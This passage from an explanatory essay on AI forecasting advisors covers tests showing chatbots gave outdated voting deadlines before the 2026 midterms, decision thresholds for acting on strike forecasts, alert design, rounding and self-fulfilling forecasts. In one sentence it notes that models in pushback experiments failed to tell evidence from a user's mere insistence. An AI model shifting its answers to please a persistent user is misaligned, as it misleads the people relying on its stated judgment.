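An advisor can also fail by repeating something that used to be true. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on questions from voters. McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In October, about 14% of the chatbots' answers on how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it had found similar results on the web version.

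According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR report, 5.9% of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. For one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

These figures don't separate outdated answers from other errors. A similar test, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), separates them for general questions in English. It classed 6% of answers as outdated, another 6% as inaccurate and 16% as incomplete or unclear, so about half of the answers that were actually wrong were outdated. Outdated answers to election questions are common because, as States United's *AI and Elections* explains, deadlines and procedures differ between states and even precincts, and change with every election.

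Giving an old registration deadline is the same failure as Marta's, even though a deadline isn't a forecast, because the answer hasn't been updated to match a change in the world. This failure is easier to fix than one in a forecast because an official source has the right answer. OpenAI says in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that it will show voting details from the organisation Democracy Works and live vote counts from the Associated Press. CyberScoop reported that the error rates of two models fell to zero in follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. But ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete 89% of the time, and links to state election websites appeared in fewer than 40% of answers.

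### Who decides when to act

Even an up-to-date forecast can cause problems if people change their plans every time it changes. Fowler, Brown and colleagues (2015), in *Spare change*, give the example of emergency managers, who plan from early forecasts and then have to revise their plans.

Suppose a shipping firm will lose $100,000 if the dockworkers strike while its cargo is in port. Diverting the cargo costs $60,000, so the firm should divert it if the chance of a strike is above 60%. If the firm later cancels the diversion, it gets back only $30,000. After diverting, it should cancel only if the chance falls below 30%, because the expected loss from a strike is then smaller than the refund.

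The advisor's weekly forecasts are 62%, 50%, 65%, 45% and 70%, and each is correct given the evidence at the time. A firm that changed its plan whenever the forecast crossed 60% would divert three times and cancel twice. It would spend $120,000, more than the strike would have cost. A firm that used both thresholds would divert once and spend $60,000.

The firm may do even better by waiting. Suppose the forecast is 62% today and the union votes tomorrow. The vote has a 60% chance of raising the forecast to 90% and a 40% chance of lowering it to 20%. If the firm diverts now, its expected cost is $56,000, allowing for the option to cancel. Waiting, and diverting only if the forecast rises, has an expected cost of $44,000, so the firm should wait even though the forecast is already above its threshold.

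An advisor might smooth its forecasts to spare the firm these decisions. But if the vote made a strike unlikely and the advisor stayed near 62% to avoid reversing its forecast, a firm that had waited would pay $60,000 to avoid an expected loss of $20,000. No degree of smoothing suits everyone either, because firms should act at different probabilities. A supermarket that can reroute its fruit for a tenth of the possible loss should act when the chance of a strike reaches 10%.

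It is better for the advisor to keep its probability current and for the user either to decide what to do or to agree on an alert rule in advance. This firm could ask for an alert when the forecast passes 60% and, once it has diverted, only when the forecast falls below 30%. The five forecasts above would then produce one alert, and the firm could still look up the 45% forecast at any time.

### What an advisor should provide

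An update on the strike could read: "The chance of a strike before 1 July is 67%, up from 40% on 13 June. We last checked this forecast on 20 June. The talks collapsed on 18 June, which is about three times as likely if a strike is coming as if one is not. The union votes on 24 June."

An AI advisor should say when it last checked for evidence, so that readers can tell whether a forecast is unchanged because nothing happened or because nobody looked. It should also give the date of the newest evidence, since a search today may find only an article from last month. For facts such as voting deadlines, it should name the election they apply to. The advisor doesn't need to revise a forecast just to make it look fresh, and language models that revisited their forecasts on a schedule often made them worse.

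An advisor that states its old forecast, its new forecast and the reason for the change lets users judge the change. Users who already knew the talks had collapsed can then avoid counting that news twice. An evaluator can also test the stated reason by withholding the report of the collapse and asking again. The forecast should return to about 40% if the reason is the real one. If it stays at 67%, something else caused the change. Naming the next important event, here the union vote, helps users decide whether to wait.

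The advisor should also distinguish evidence from insistence, which models in the pushback experiments often failed to do. If a user merely repeats that there won't be a strike, the advisor should keep its forecast and ask what the user knows. If the user replies with real evidence, the update should list it and name the user as the source. To avoid the selection problem, the advisor should search for reports on both sides and show the user the strongest one against their view.

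Finally, the advisor needs a record that others can score. For each question, the record should contain the exact wording, the rule for deciding the outcome, and every forecast with the time it was made. The provider must not be able to edit old entries or leave out questions that went badly. Users can't build such a record alone. A firm that asked ten questions a year would take five years to collect the fifty or so needed to tell Ruth's judgment from Marta's. A provider could pool questions from many users, with their consent, and let an outside body calculate the scores. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that such feedback could matter a great deal, but they tested showing the correct answers after each conversation, and a published average score may have less effect.

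### Objections

Users may start to ignore alerts if many are false. Even a perfectly calibrated advisor will produce false alarms. If the firm gets an alert each time the forecast passes 60%, up to 40% of the alerts will be for disputes that end without a strike. The supermarket, with its threshold of 10%, could see nine false alarms out of ten. Everyday Psych's *Weather People Psychology* retells a case from LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) in which officials who remembered earlier false alarms decided not to close schools and government offices before a storm. About a million drivers then tried to leave the city on icy roads, causing an 18-hour traffic jam. A higher threshold would mean fewer false alarms but more missed events. Putting the probability in the alert may work better. Burgeno and Joslyn cite research in which probabilities preserved trust more than lowering the false-alarm rate did.

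A forecast of 67% may also look more precise than it is, especially if the model would answer 62% or 72% on another try. Rounding to the nearest ten points barely reduces accuracy, adding less than 0.001 to the Brier score on average. But it can make a change from 64% to 66% look like a jump from 60% to 70%, and it hides the difference between 1% and 4%, which matters for rare disasters. The advisor could show users a rounded number or a range and keep the exact number in the record. Rounding doesn't help if the probabilities are wrong. In the first snow experiment, half the participants also saw probabilities that had no relation to how often heavy snow fell, and adding them made no significant difference to trust.

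The hardest objection concerns forecasts that influence the events they describe. Suppose a strike has a 70% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and every ten points of a published forecast lowers that chance by four points, because the employer worries more and makes a better offer. Publishing 70% would reduce the chance to 42%, making the forecast wrong. Only a forecast of 50% would still be correct after publication. The answer to one firm's private question won't affect a strike, but a chatbot that gives the same answer to millions of people might.

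Some forecasts instead help bring about what they predict. If depositors stay calm when they read that a bank has a 10% chance of collapse, but rush to withdraw their money when they read 90%, both forecasts could prove accurate. A scoring rule can't determine which one the advisor should publish. A conditional forecast, such as the chance of a strike if the employer makes no new offer, reduces the problem because a new offer no longer makes it wrong. But if the employer makes a new offer, nobody can score the forecast.
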